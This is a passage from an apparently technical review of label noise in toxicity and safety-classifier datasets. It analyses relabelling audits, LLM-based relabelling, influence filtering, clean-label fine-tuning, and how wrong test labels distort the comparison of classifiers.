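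They estimated the error rates from how often the labels of three neighbouring texts agree, then used those rates to decide how many labels to change. The calculation resembles estimating raters' accuracy from their votes, but uses the neighbours' labels instead of three votes on the same item. It assumes that neighbouring texts have the same true label and that, at least among similar texts, error rates depend only on the class. This method would also fail on coded insults, because their nearest neighbours are often other coded insults with the same wrong label.

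The method changed between 2.2% and 15.1% of the labels, or 6.2% on average. Zhu and colleagues trained one BERT model on the original labels and another on the corrected labels, then tested both on items where the two sets of labels agreed. The scores in the table are F1 for Civil Comments and accuracy for the other datasets, both as percentages.

| Labels | Share changed | Trained on original labels | Trained on corrected labels |
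|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments: toxicity | 4.8 | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| Severe toxicity | 5.4 | 8.3 | 26.5 |
| Obscene | 2.2 | 54.4 | 55.5 |
| Sexually explicit | 2.4 | 55.5 | 60.0 |
| Identity attack | 5.7 | 55.4 | 64.8 |
| Insult | 4.4 | 71.9 | 73.7 |
| Threat | 4.0 | 37.6 | 51.0 |
| BeaverTails | 7.0 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| SafeRLHF | 4.5 | 90.2 | 91.3 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.1 | 48.0 | 63.2 |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.4 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

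Correcting the labels improved results every time, for GPT-2 as well. The gains ranged from less than a point to 18 points. On BeaverTails, changing 7% of the labels raised BERT's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

The two highest error shares have more to do with the audit than with the raters, because the audit reused labels that were correct for a different question. In the Anthropic Harmless dataset, raters had said which of two conversations was less harmful. The researchers labelled that one "harmless" and the other "harmful", so whenever both were harmful, one got a wrong label. A classifier trained on these labels did no better than guessing. In the Red-Team dataset, the researchers gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. In one example, a user asks for help with a plan, the assistant asks what exactly they need, and the exchange was labelled harmful.

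On BeaverTails, the audit may make the opposite mistake and flag correct labels. The dataset has several answers to each question, so a text's nearest neighbours are probably the same question with other answers. A refusal and a helpful reply to a question about robbing a shop should have different labels, even though the texts are similar.

### How many of the corrections were right

Zhu and colleagues asked in-house raters to check 1,000 comments whose toxicity labels their method had flagged as wrong. The raters agreed that only 415 of those labels were wrong, and they found 189 wrong labels in another 1,000 comments that the method had not flagged. The researchers divide 415 by the total of 604 and report that the method detects 69% of errors. That figure is too high because the two samples were the same size, while the method flagged only 4.8% of the whole dataset. If we weight the samples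 by their shares of the dataset, about 20% of all toxicity labels are wrong by the in-house raters' standard, and the method found about a tenth of them.

By the same standard, changing the 1,000 flagged labels corrects 415 and makes 585 wrong. Classifiers still improved, possibly because 903 of the changes were from "non-toxic" to "toxic". The in-house raters considered 366 of the 1,000 comments toxic. The original labels identify 24 of these, and the changed labels identify 342. Judged against the raters, the changes raise the labels' F1 from 0.10 to 0.54 but lower their accuracy from 58.5% to 41.5%.

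A classifier trained on the changed labels will flag more comments and miss fewer toxic ones. When Zhu and colleagues tested BERT on the 2,000 comments from this check, F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.54. Lowering the original classifier's cut-off might have produced some of that gain, but the study didn't test this.

The method looks more useful for deciding which labels people should check. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it would save 90% of the work of finding toxic comments mislabelled as "non-toxic". However, they assume that only 3% of comments are mislabelled in this way, and a random search takes longer when errors are rarer. In their own two samples, 41.5% of the flagged labels and 18.9% of the unflagged ones were wrong. At those rates, a rater would find errors about twice as fast by checking flagged comments instead of unflagged ones, a much smaller saving than 90%.

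### Relabelling with language models

A language model that applies the written policy doesn't depend on the raters' labels, so it could help find mistakes that the raters made consistently. Two recent projects have used language models to relabel safety data on a large scale.

*Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes guard models that cover toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection. The researchers collected data from public and private sources and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain and label each item. Gemini's label differed from the existing one for 20.9% of 48,218 texts. It labelled 9,738 supposed violations as acceptable, and only 341 supposedly acceptable texts as violations. The researchers had noticed that many of the original labels depended on keywords and ignored the context, which would explain why most of the changes went in one direction. They checked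 samples of Gemini's labels by hand, but don't report how many they thought were wrong.

The researchers were more careful with images. Gemini disagreed with 20.3% of 17,004 image labels, but they kept every image that already counted as a violation, so only 1,353 labels (8%) could change.

A disagreement between Gemini and the original label isn't necessarily an error. The source datasets had different policies, and Avinash and colleagues had first mapped the datasets' labels onto the four new categories by hand. Some of the changes may correct the mapping, and others may reflect a more lenient reading of the policy. The paper doesn't compare guard models trained on the old labels with ones trained on the new labels. Its counts include the test items, so Gemini's labels also shaped the test. The paper's good scores therefore partly measure how well a small model imitates Gemini.

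*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets, including 4,425 from BeaverTails. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each labeled whether a conversation was unsafe and which of 15 categories it violated. The researchers accepted a label only if all three models gave exactly the same answer, which happened for 20,133 conversations. Human raters settled the other 12,327 (38%), though many of these disputes may have been about the category and not about whether the conversation was safe.

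This arrangement puts human effort where it is most likely to matter. But models, like raters, can all misread the same item, which then gets a unanimous wrong label that no person checks. Using models from three companies should make this less likely, though the companies train their models on similar text. Mo and colleagues describe daily spot checks of the human raters' work, but no similar check of the unanimous labels.

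GuardZoo doesn't show how much the relabelling helped either. Eight existing guard models scored between 45% and 77% on the new labels, and between 87% and 89% after fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning on GuardZoo also teaches a model the new policy, so we can't attribute the gain to cleaner labels. Separating the two effects would require training the same model on the original labels, mapped to the new categories, and testing it on the adjudicated ones.

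### Filtering with a trusted set

*SafeLens* (2026) does include such a comparison, for a guard model that classifies videos. Nahin, Askari and colleagues started from SafeWatch, a dataset of two million videos that other researchers had labelled mostly by machine, only about 6% of which is public. They found several wrong labels in a random sample, so they filtered the public videos using a separate set of 644 videos whose labels they trusted.

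They measured how training on one video affects the model's loss on another. A training step on video i moves the weights by −η∇ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on that video and η is the size of the step. The loss on a trusted video j then changes by approximately

−η ∇ℓᵢ · ∇ℓⱼ

The influence of video i on video j is the product ∇ℓᵢ · ∇ℓⱼ. If it is positive, learning from video i also improves the prediction for video j. Nahin and colleagues kept a training video only if its average influence was positive on trusted videos of the same category and not negative on the whole trusted set.

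This procedure can find errors that confident learning would miss. A similar filter for text could use a trusted set that includes coded insults experts have labelled "harmful". Training on another coded insult labelled "harmless" would make the model worse on those examples, so the filter would remove it, however many raters had made the same mistake. The filter would fail if the trusted labels came from the same raters.

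The filter kept 48,337 videos, about 40% of the public part of SafeWatch. The paper describes this as 2.4% of SafeWatch, but that counts the whole dataset, most of which the researchers never had access to. On 535 AI-generated test videos, the average accuracy across categories was 73.9% with all the public data. It rose to 76.7% with the videos the filter chose by influence, and fell to 73.0% with a random selection of the same size and mix of categories.

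The gain may not come from removing wrong labels. The filter discarded 80% of the videos in the violence category, and surely most of those were labelled correctly. A correctly labelled video can have negative influence if it is unusual or looks unlike the trusted ones. Two graduate students labelled 100 of the videos the filter kept, and agreed with the existing labels almost as often as with each other. They didn't label any of the videos it removed, so nobody knows how many of those had wrong labels.

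Nahin and colleagues used the 644 trusted videos to choose training data and to tune their system. A simpler method is to train the model directly on trusted examples after it has learned from the rest of the data.

### Training on the clean labels last

Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) tested this approach in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*. They needed a dataset with a few good labels and many worse ones, marked to show which were which. No suitable public dataset existed, so they made one from Civil Comments.

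They treated the original labels as clean. Each was typically the share of four or six raters who had voted "toxic". To produce noisy labels, they trained nine copies of BERT on 220,000 comments, stopped after one pass through the data, and averaged the models' predictions on other comments. These predictions matched the clean labels 95% of the time, with an AUC of 96%. The final training data had 878,620 comments with noisy labels and 46,232 (5%) with clean ones.

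The researchers then trained a BERT classifier in five ways:

- **Clean only**: train on the 46,232 clean labels and ignore the rest.
- **Naive**: train on everything and ignore which labels are clean.
- **One-hot**: train on everything, and tell the final layers of the network which kind of label each comment has.
- **Multi-head**: train on everything, with one output for clean labels and another for noisy ones.
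- **Loss correction**: train on everything, and adjust the predictions for noisy labels using estimated error rates.

They trained the last four models further on the clean labels alone, with a much smaller step size. All four ended with an AUC between 94.86% and 94.94%. Without the extra training, the multi-head model reached 94.7%, and the clean-only, naive and one-hot models reached between 94.2% and 94.3%.

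The naive model had already seen all the clean labels, mixed in with the noisy ones. Training it on the clean labels again at the end raised its AUC by 0.6 points, which means that the share of toxic and non-toxic pairs it ranked in the wrong order fell by about a tenth. The noisy labels were useful too. A model trained only on clean labels soon began to overfit, and training had to stop after two to five passes.

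The elaborate methods made no difference once the model had this final round of training. The multi-head model performed better than the naive one before that round, but only equally well afterwards. Loss correction was also awkward to apply. Nanda and colleagues estimated that 5% of non-toxic comments had been mislabelled "toxic" and 40% of toxic ones "non-toxic", but they had few clearly toxic comments on which to base the second estimate. The correction also pushed the network towards scores much too close to zero.

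### Better noisy labels and fairness

The benefit of the final step depended heavily on the quality of the noisy labels. When Nanda and colleagues trained the nine labelling models on 880,000 comments instead of 220,000, the accuracy of the noisy labels rose from 95% to 95.5%, and their AUC from 96% to 97%. The final round of training then improved on the naive model by only 0.1 points, and the multi-head model lost its advantage. The researchers hadn't expected such a small change in label quality to matter so much, and warned that their results may not carry over to other data.

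They also tested how the classifiers treated comments that mention any of 13 identity groups, defined by race, religion, sexuality or gender. They measured the AUC among comments that mention a group, and how well the model ranked toxic comments about other subjects above harmless comments that mention the group. The models with the final round of training did best on both measures, but both tend to rise with overall AUC, so the result may not reflect any reduction in bias.

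The third measure compares two harmless comments, one that mentions the group and one that doesn't. An unbiased model would score the first one higher half the time. The models did so between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time. Training on clean labels alone gave the lowest figure, so using the noisy labels made the bias slightly worse, and no training method came close to removing it. Presumably the models learned most of it from the clean labels, which came from ordinary crowd raters. An operator who wants to remove this bias would need different labels or a training method that explicitly addresses it.

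The main limitation is that a neural network produced the noisy labels. Nanda and colleagues argue that its errors are more realistic than random flips, because it makes more mistakes on difficult comments, as people do. But BERT both produced the labels and learned from them, so the classifier may have found the errors unusually easy to reproduce. The noisy labels were also very good, with a higher AUC (96%) than any classifier in the study, because the networks that produced them had trained on 220,000 human labels. Real crowd labels may be far worse than expert labels, and a small clean set might then add much more.

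### What clean labels can replace

The experiment suggests that a small clean set can replace noise-handling methods. Training on the clean set last is simple, and more elaborate methods did no better in this study. None of the methods without this final step matched it, even though they all had the same labels. Multi-head training came closest, but it also requires knowing which labels are clean.

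Training on both clean and noisy labels, however, works better than training on either alone. In the earlier experiments with clothing photographs and chatbot answers, using both raised accuracy by four to five points over the better one alone. The gain was much smaller in the toxicity experiment, which is consistent with the high quality of its noisy labels.

A small clean set helps little with content it hardly contains. If one post in a thousand contains a coded insult, 1,000 randomly chosen clean examples will include about one, and even a set as large as the 46,232 comments in the toxicity study would include only about 46. The developer therefore has to search for examples of rare harms to send to the experts. A good place to search is among posts where the raters disagree with a language model that was given the policy.

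## How wrong test labels distort the comparison

Teams need accurate test labels to measure whether a training technique makes up for bad training labels, but most get both sets from the same raters or the same labelling model. Measured accuracy is then too high for a classifier that has learned the mistakes in those labels, and too low for one that has avoided them.

### Scoring against labels that are 10% wrong

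Suppose a test set has 1,000 items with two possible labels, and 100 of the labels are wrong. Classifier A is right on 950 items. Its 50 errors have nothing to do with the label errors, so about 45 fall on correctly labelled items and 5 on mislabelled ones. With only two classes, a wrong answer on a mislabelled item matches the label. A therefore matches 855 correct labels and 5 wrong ones, and scores 86%.

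Classifier B is right on only 920 of the 1,000 items, and all 80 of its errors fall on mislabelled ones. It therefore matches all 900 correct labels and 80 of the wrong ones, and scores 98%, twelve points higher than the more accurate classifier.

In general, let e be the classifier's true error rate, r the share of wrong labels, and o the share of items on which the classifier and the label are both wrong. Then

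score = 1 − e − r + 2o

At a given error rate, each point of error that falls on mislabelled rather than correctly labelled items raises the score by two points. B is an extreme case, but it would match A's score even if only 20 of its 80 errors fell on mislabelled items.

The coded insults from the theory section, which make up 8% of traffic, are a less extreme example. A classifier that flags them all is 80 points more accurate on those posts than one that leaves them up when both are scored against the experts' judgement, but 20 points less accurate when they are scored against a single rater's label for each post. Over the whole test set, the single-rater labels turn the first classifier's true lead of 6.4 points into a deficit of 1.6 points.

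Some of the experiments described earlier have this problem, including Twitter's comparison and the Protect guard models, whose training and test labels came from the same source.

### When the ranking survives

Wrong test labels do much less harm if they are unrelated to the classifiers' errors. Like uniform noise in training labels, they then shrink the gap between two classifiers without reversing it. With 10% of labels wrong, a true lead of 3 points appears as 2.4. The better classifier still scores higher if the test set is large enough.

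The ranking can change when the labels are worse on the items that only the better classifier gets right. Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 6.5% of items, and the worse one alone is right on 3.5%, so the true lead is 3 points. If 70% of the labels are correct on the first group and 90% on the second, the measured lead is

(0.7 − 0.3) × 6.5 − (0.9 − 0.1) × 3.5 = 2.6 − 2.8 = −0.2 points

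The worse classifier wins, even though most of the labels in both groups are correct.

We should expect label errors to favour the worse classifier in this way when one model has learned from the raters' labels and another from cleaner ones, because the first model has learned some of the raters' mistakes. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, call it unusual for label errors to favour the worse classifier, which may be true of benchmarks in general.

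### Image models on corrected labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for this effect in image classifiers. They first checked ten common test sets of images, text and audio, none of them about safety. They used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, then had five crowd workers review each flagged label, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The figure ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for sketches, and was 2.9% for film reviews.

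The researchers then compared 34 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Correcting the test labels hardly changed the overall ranking, but it changed the ranking a lot on the 1,428 photographs that had a wrong label and a clear right one. The table shows how often four of the models gave each label, as percentages.

| Model | Original, wrong label | Corrected label |
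|---|---|---|
| NASNet-Large | 19.6 | 66.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5 | 82.4 |
| SqueezeNet | 9.7 | 63.7 |

NASNet-Large repeated the wrong labels more often than any other model and ranked 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, repeated them least often and ranked first. But small networks don't always rank well. SqueezeNet, which is smaller still, ranked 32nd on both sets of labels.

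The researchers removed correctly labelled photographs from the test set to estimate how common mislabelled ones would have to be to change the overall ranking. They report that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 on corrected labels once the 1,428 mislabelled photographs make up 9% of the test set, compared with 2.9% originally. On the original labels, ResNet-50 stays ahead throughout.

The 9% figure looks too low. ResNet-18 leads by 8.7 points on the 1,428 photographs, so by the paper's formula the two models could be equally accurate at 9% only if ResNet-50 led by less than a point on the remaining photographs. The accuracies usually quoted for these models differ by about six points, which would put the point of equal accuracy nearer 40%.

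The method of correction may also have favoured some models. A ResNet-50 picked out the suspicious ImageNet labels and proposed replacements, which crowd workers then accepted or rejected. ResNets had the two best scores on the corrected labels. Northcutt and colleagues repeated the comparison on the ten-class photographs from earlier sections and found a similar pattern, but that finding is based on only 18 images.

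The true share of wrong labels is probably higher than 3.3%. Experts who reviewed 1,934 ImageNet photographs found fault with 16% of the labels that confident learning had not flagged, which suggests that nearly 20% of all labels in that test set are wrong. However, more than half of the unflagged labels they faulted were on photographs that two labels could reasonably describe.

The researchers changed only the test set and did not retrain the models on noisier labels. They say they can't tell whether the larger models learned the errors from the training data or whether their designers had tuned them too closely to the test set. Either way, a team with only the original labels would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

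### Rechecking one model's failures

Developers of guard models have begun to recheck test labels too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI and an Indian university, describes two small guard models that screen prompts under a written policy called a constitution. The smaller model had an F1 of 0.909 on public English benchmarks. The developers then reviewed 1,420 apparent failures from two rounds of testing and decided in each case whether the model's answer or the label matched the constitution.

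They judged that the benchmark was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the model in 648, and found 41 too ambiguous to settle. The benchmark was wrong in 77% of the supposedly missed harms but only 3% of the supposed false alarms. These percentages imply that the 1,420 failures included roughly 930 missed harms and 490 false alarms. Correcting the labels raised the model's F1 to 0.953 and cut the share of harmful prompts it missed from 9.5% to 3.1%.

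Some of these corrections are hard to dispute. One benchmark prompt labeled "harmful" asks for a joke about men, and another asks for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". But the report doesn't name the reviewers, say how often they agreed with one another, or say whether they knew which answer was the model's. The reviewers also applied the same constitution that the developers had used to generate the training data. Reviewers who apply the policy a model was trained on will tend to side with the model, even where the benchmark's raters applied their own policy correctly.

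If the reviewers had simply sided with the model, they would also have excused its false alarms, but they excused very few. The pattern looks more like the effect of a lenient policy. Gemini's relabelling for the Protect guard models also changed far more labels from "violation" to "acceptable" than the reverse.

A more basic problem is that the developers rechecked only failures. Suppose someone did this for the two classifiers in the first example. B has 20 apparent failures, all on mislabelled items that it got right. Correcting those labels raises its score from 98% to 100%, because nobody rechecks the 80 items on which B and the label are both wrong. A has 140 apparent failures, and correcting the 95 wrong labels among them raises its score from 86% to 95.5%, close to its true accuracy of 95%. The corrected score is always too high by o, the share of items on which the classifier and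 the label are both wrong. The procedure therefore inflates a model's score most when the model has learned the most label errors.

The HaloGuard developers call their corrected figures a conservative lower bound because they counted ambiguous cases as failures and, in one of the two rounds, reviewed only 74% of the missed harms and 63% of the false alarms. But they didn't check the model's apparent successes, so the figures could be too high or too low. HaloGuard's training data came mainly from its constitution and not from the benchmarks' raters, so the model may share few of the raters' mistakes. Reviewing a few hundred random successes would have settled whether the figures are a lower bound.

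The developers didn't recheck the failures of rival guard models either. Any rival that let the joke about men through was also marked wrong, and its score might rise as much as HaloGuard's after a review. The report's main comparison uses uncorrected scores for every model, which is fairer than comparing HaloGuard's corrected score of 0.953 with a rival's uncorrected one.

### Scoring against consistent opinions

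Some content has no settled answer for an adjudicator to find. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore measure how many people would agree with a toxicity classifier's decisions. To avoid penalising the classifier for raters' slips, they compare its decisions with each rater's "primary label", the label that rater would give most often if asked about the same comment many times.

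The researchers used about 100,000 repeat judgements in the Civil Comments data to estimate how often raters depart from their primary labels. If a rater departs from the primary label with probability f, two of that rater's labels on the same comment differ with probability 2f(1 − f). On comments that 55–60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so f is about 18%. Removing these random departures from a 60–40 vote leaves a split of about 65–35. The researchers then drew ten primary labels for each comment and scored the classifier against all of them.

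A classifier based on a popular competition entry had an AUC of 0.973 against majority labels, but only 0.726 against primary labels. Its recall fell from 0.83 to 0.50. Even a hypothetical classifier that always predicted the majority label reached an AUC of only 0.734 and a recall of 0.49. That recall means about half of all consistent "toxic" opinions are about comments that most raters don't consider toxic. Predicting the majority label did much better on more clear-cut tasks, matching 99.7% of primary labels for word meanings and 91.1% for photographs.

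These figures are rough. When Gordon and colleagues estimated f by a different method, the imaginary classifier's AUC rose to 0.806. They also tested the correction on 2,662 cases in which a rater had labelled the same comment at least three times, so the rater's usual answer was known. The correction moved the measured AUC only about a third of the way towards the AUC based on those usual answers. And 0.734 isn't strictly a ceiling, because the imaginary classifier only answers yes or no. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would have a higher AUC.

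The results suggest that predicting the majority label more accurately may do little to satisfy individual users. Predicting it perfectly would add less than 0.01 to this classifier's AUC, though it would raise precision from 0.51 to 0.77.

The method is less useful for a safety classifier with a stated policy. A rater who has misread the policy will probably give the same wrong answer every time, and that answer then counts as a primary label. So the correction removes slips but leaves shared misreadings, which are the errors a classifier learns most easily.

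### How many raters a test item needs

Teams often pay for three or five votes per test item and keep the majority label. Dorner and Hardt prove that this is usually wasteful for finding the better of two classifiers. With a large enough budget, one vote on each of 3,000 items is better than three votes on each of 1,000. Collecting three votes per item makes the measured gap between the classifiers at most 1.5 times as large, while tripling the number of items reduces the random error by a factor of 1.73.

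Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, agree that adding items helps more than adding raters when the measure is accuracy against the majority vote. But they conclude that three to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often require more than ten. They base this advice on simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). The simulated raters give each answer as often as people did in real datasets, including toxicity ratings and the DICES safety conversations. The researchers compared a simulated model that answers as the raters do with one that answers slightly differently, and varied the number of items and raters to see when a test could reliably tell the two models apart.

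For every dataset, 1,000 votes or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always used more than ten raters per item. Extra raters help most when the measure compares the full split of opinion, because three votes are too few to distinguish a 60–40 split from an 80–20 one. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 votes per item can be the best use of a fixed budget.

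The best number of raters per item is higher still if the simulation accounts for raters' habits, such as general strictness, that carry over from one item to the next. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for these habits raised that number from 9 to 20 for toxicity ratings and from 40 to 100 for DICES.

But these simulations treat the raters' votes as the truth. They show how many votes a team needs to get a repeatable result, which can still be wrong. Extra votes bring the result closer to the policy only if most raters are right about the disputed content. In the earlier example with labels that were 70% and 90% correct, taking the majority of three independent votes turns the better classifier's deficit of 0.2 points into a lead of 0.4. For the coded insults, a single rater flags 44% of the harmful ones, but a majority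 of five flags only 39%, so extra votes increase the better classifier's deficit beyond 1.6 points.

### What a fair test set requires

A fair test of whether training techniques can replace clean labels needs test labels that don't come from the raters or models that labeled the training data. The obvious choice is experts who apply the policy the operator will enforce. They shouldn't see the original label or any classifier's answer. At least two experts should judge each item independently, so that the team can report how often they agree. If they can't settle on a label for an item, the team should count it separately instead of forcing a label on it.

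To compare two classifiers, experts only have to judge the items on which the classifiers disagree. When both give the same answer, the correct label can't affect the difference between their accuracies. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 400 of 4,000 items, and the experts side with the first on 220 and the second on 180. The first classifier is then one percentage point more accurate, and that lead is about twice its standard error. This procedure treats both classifiers alike, unlike a review of only one model's failures.

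To estimate each classifier's actual accuracy or F1, the experts also have to judge a random sample of the other 3,600 items, which contain any mistakes that all the classifiers share. Shared mistakes are likely if every classifier in the comparison learned from the same raters. For example, classifiers trained with ten different noise-resistant methods might all fail to flag the coded insults, and experts who checked only the items on which the classifiers disagreed would miss those errors. The comparison should therefore include a classifier trained on clean labels, or at least a language model that applies the written policy directly.

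Rare harms need their own test items and score. A random test set of 4,000 posts might include only four examples of a rare harm, and a classifier that misses all of them loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

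## Whether a larger model makes up for worse labels

A larger model usually learns more in pretraining, so it may already recognise a threat or a scam before fine-tuning, and wrong labels may mislead it less. But it also has more capacity, so it can memorise more wrong labels and copy the raters' mistakes in finer detail. A team with poor labels could therefore get better or worse results by paying for a larger model.

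Experiments in earlier sections gave conflicting results on whether larger models handle label noise better. Llama-2 withstood heavy random noise much better than the far smaller Qwen2, but NASNet-Large repeated wrong ImageNet labels more often than the much smaller ResNet-18. Neither study compared the gain from a larger model with the gain from better labels. That comparison requires at least four classifiers, with a small and a large model each trained once on the worse labels and once on the better labels.

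### Google's ad-safety experiment

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a comparison of this kind from Google's work on unsafe ads. They fine-tuned two versions of Gemini Nano, a small language model, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, on two tasks. One task was harder than the other, judging by how well experts agreed on it. Each task had about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, around 95% of them "benign".

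The expert labels came from a different procedure, which the post explains using clickbait as its example:

1. A language model reads a description of the policy and labels a large number of ads.
2. The researchers cluster the "clickbait" ads and the "benign" ads separately, and look for clusters that overlap.
3. In the overlapping clusters, they find pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels, and send these to experts.
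4. They use some of the expert labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it. The improved model then starts the next round.

They stopped when the scores no longer improved, after six rounds on the easier task and five on the harder one. By then they had about 400 expert-labelled ads for training and 250 for testing on the easier task, and about 250 and 150 on the harder one. The table shows Cohen's kappa against the experts.

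| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| The crowd labels themselves | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The expert labels raised the larger model's kappa by 56% on the easier task and 65% on the harder one, but barely changed the smaller model's. If size made up for bad labels, we would expect the smaller model to gain more from good ones.

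A team that started with the smaller model and crowd labels, and could change only one, would still have done better to change the model. Changing only the model raised kappa by 0.12 and 0.10, while changing only the labels raised it by 0.01 and 0. Changing both raised it by 0.32 and 0.25, far more than the sum of the separate gains.

The last two rows of the table show, however, that wrong labels can't have been the only thing limiting these models' scores. A model that reproduced the crowd's labels perfectly would have scored about 0.59 and 0.41, and every model scored lower, including the larger one trained on expert labels. A much larger model might therefore have gained a good deal from the crowd labels alone.

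### What else changed besides the labels

The expert sets differed from the crowd sets in at least four ways. Their labels were better, they had several hundred times fewer labels, their ads were borderline cases, and about 40% of those ads broke the policy, compared with 5% in the crowd sets. The post credits both the selection and the quality of the labels, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

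The test ads came from the same selection as the expert training ads, which probably put the crowd-trained models at a disadvantage. A model trained on data with 5% violations tends to score ads too low when violations are more common. If the only difference in the test ads were that 40% were violations, the odds that any given ad was a violation would be almost 13 times as high, and the right cut-off on the model's score would be about 0.07 instead of 0.5. The post doesn't mention adjusting the cut-off. Some of the larger model's gain could therefore come from the balance of the training data rather than from who labelled it.

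Fine-tuning on the same borderline ads with crowd labels would have settled much of this. Krause and Chang must have had those labels, because they measured the crowd's agreement with the experts on exactly these ads. A kappa near 0.56 would have meant that the improvement came from selecting borderline ads, and a kappa near 0.36 would have meant that it came from the experts' labels.

The smaller model's result is also ambiguous, because the model might be unable to learn these policies from any labels, or it might just need more than 400 examples. Either way, matching the result of 100,000 crowd labels with 400 expert ones is a large reduction in the number of labels.

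On 150 test ads, a kappa of around 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the gain of 0.15 on the harder task could be partly due to chance and is less certain than "65%" suggests. The gain on the easier task is larger and was measured on more ads.

Krause and Chang say that in their experience, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only if the experts agree at a kappa above 0.8. When 40% of ads are violations, a kappa of 0.8 means that two experts agree on about 90% of ads. If their errors are independent, each is right about 95% of the time. The threshold seems a sensible rule of thumb for a training set of a few hundred ads, where each wrong label has a large effect. But the experts on the harder task reached only 0.78, and on that task the larger model's kappa rose by 65%. The post doesn't give the data behind the threshold.

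### Human and model labels on TikTok comments

Borderline selection is less of a problem in a more recent study, which compares label sources on the same comments. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German comments on the TikTok accounts of six political parties. A language model picked out 25,974 comments about immigration, and six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of them. The researchers set aside comments with several votes for testing and used 3,800 comments with a single vote each as the human training set.

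GPT-5.2, from OpenAI, and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, labelled the whole pool. People and models answered the same two questions about each comment: whether it refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. In a pilot with a single overall question, the raters agreed very little (kappa of 0.175).

The researchers then trained four BERT-type encoders on each set of labels. The encoders differ in design and pretraining, so this tests model type more than size. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments, over ten runs.

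| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 3,800 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| GPT-5.2, 3,800 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.2, 24,774 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3.5, 3,800 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| Qwen3.5, 24,774 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

With equal numbers of labels, GPT-5.2's were clearly better than the human ones for one encoder and about as good for the other three, and Qwen3.5's were slightly worse. With the full pool, GPT-5.2's labels outperformed the human labels by 0.024 to 0.045 on three encoders. GPT-5.2's labels cost $28, compared with $316 for the 3,800 human labels.

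The exception is german-bert, which was the best of the four encoders with human labels and the worst with the large GPT-5.2 set. It got worse as the number of GPT-5.2 labels grew. The choice of encoder changed the score by at most 0.015 with human labels and 0.053 with the large GPT-5.2 set. A team that compared encoders on one set of labels and then switched to the other could easily have picked the wrong encoder.

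Both sets of training labels are noisy, so this result doesn't show that good models overcome bad labels. The crowd raters confirmed only 61% of the comments GPT-5.2 had marked as hostile, but the human training labels are single votes from people who agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.47. The study has no expert training labels, though an expert checked 120 test comments and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them. The test labels come from the same raters as the human training labels, which should favour the human-trained classifiers, so the advantage of GPT-5.2's labels may be larger than it appears.

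A side experiment does vary label quality within one source. The researchers had GPT-5.2 label the comments again with a single overall question instead of two. With the single question, it marked far more comments as hostile, apparently because it reacted to any negative mention of immigration. With 3,800 labels, every encoder's macro F1 was 0.018 to 0.050 higher with the two-question labels. With the full pool, the difference was at most 0.021, so more labels partly made up for the worse prompt.

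Some mistakes appeared in all four sets of model labels (two from GPT-5.2 and two from Qwen3.5). In each set, the share of comments about border control labeled "hostile" was 45 to 63 percentage points higher than in the human set. There were too few such comments to affect the overall scores much.

Training on model labels also made the classifiers more confident when they were wrong. With human labels, 2–14% of an encoder's errors had a confidence above 0.90. That share rose to 11–30% with the large GPT-5.2 set and 21–39% with the large Qwen3.5 set. A platform that sends only low-confidence cases to human moderators would therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes, even where the classifier makes fewer overall.

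The study is also relevant to Google's selection procedure. Hakimi and colleagues tried four ways of choosing the most informative comments to label, and none reliably beat picking them at random. However, about a fifth of the comments in their pool were hostile, while fewer than 1% of the ads in Google's traffic are clickbait, and selection can help much more when violations are that rare.

### Comparisons in which the test also changed

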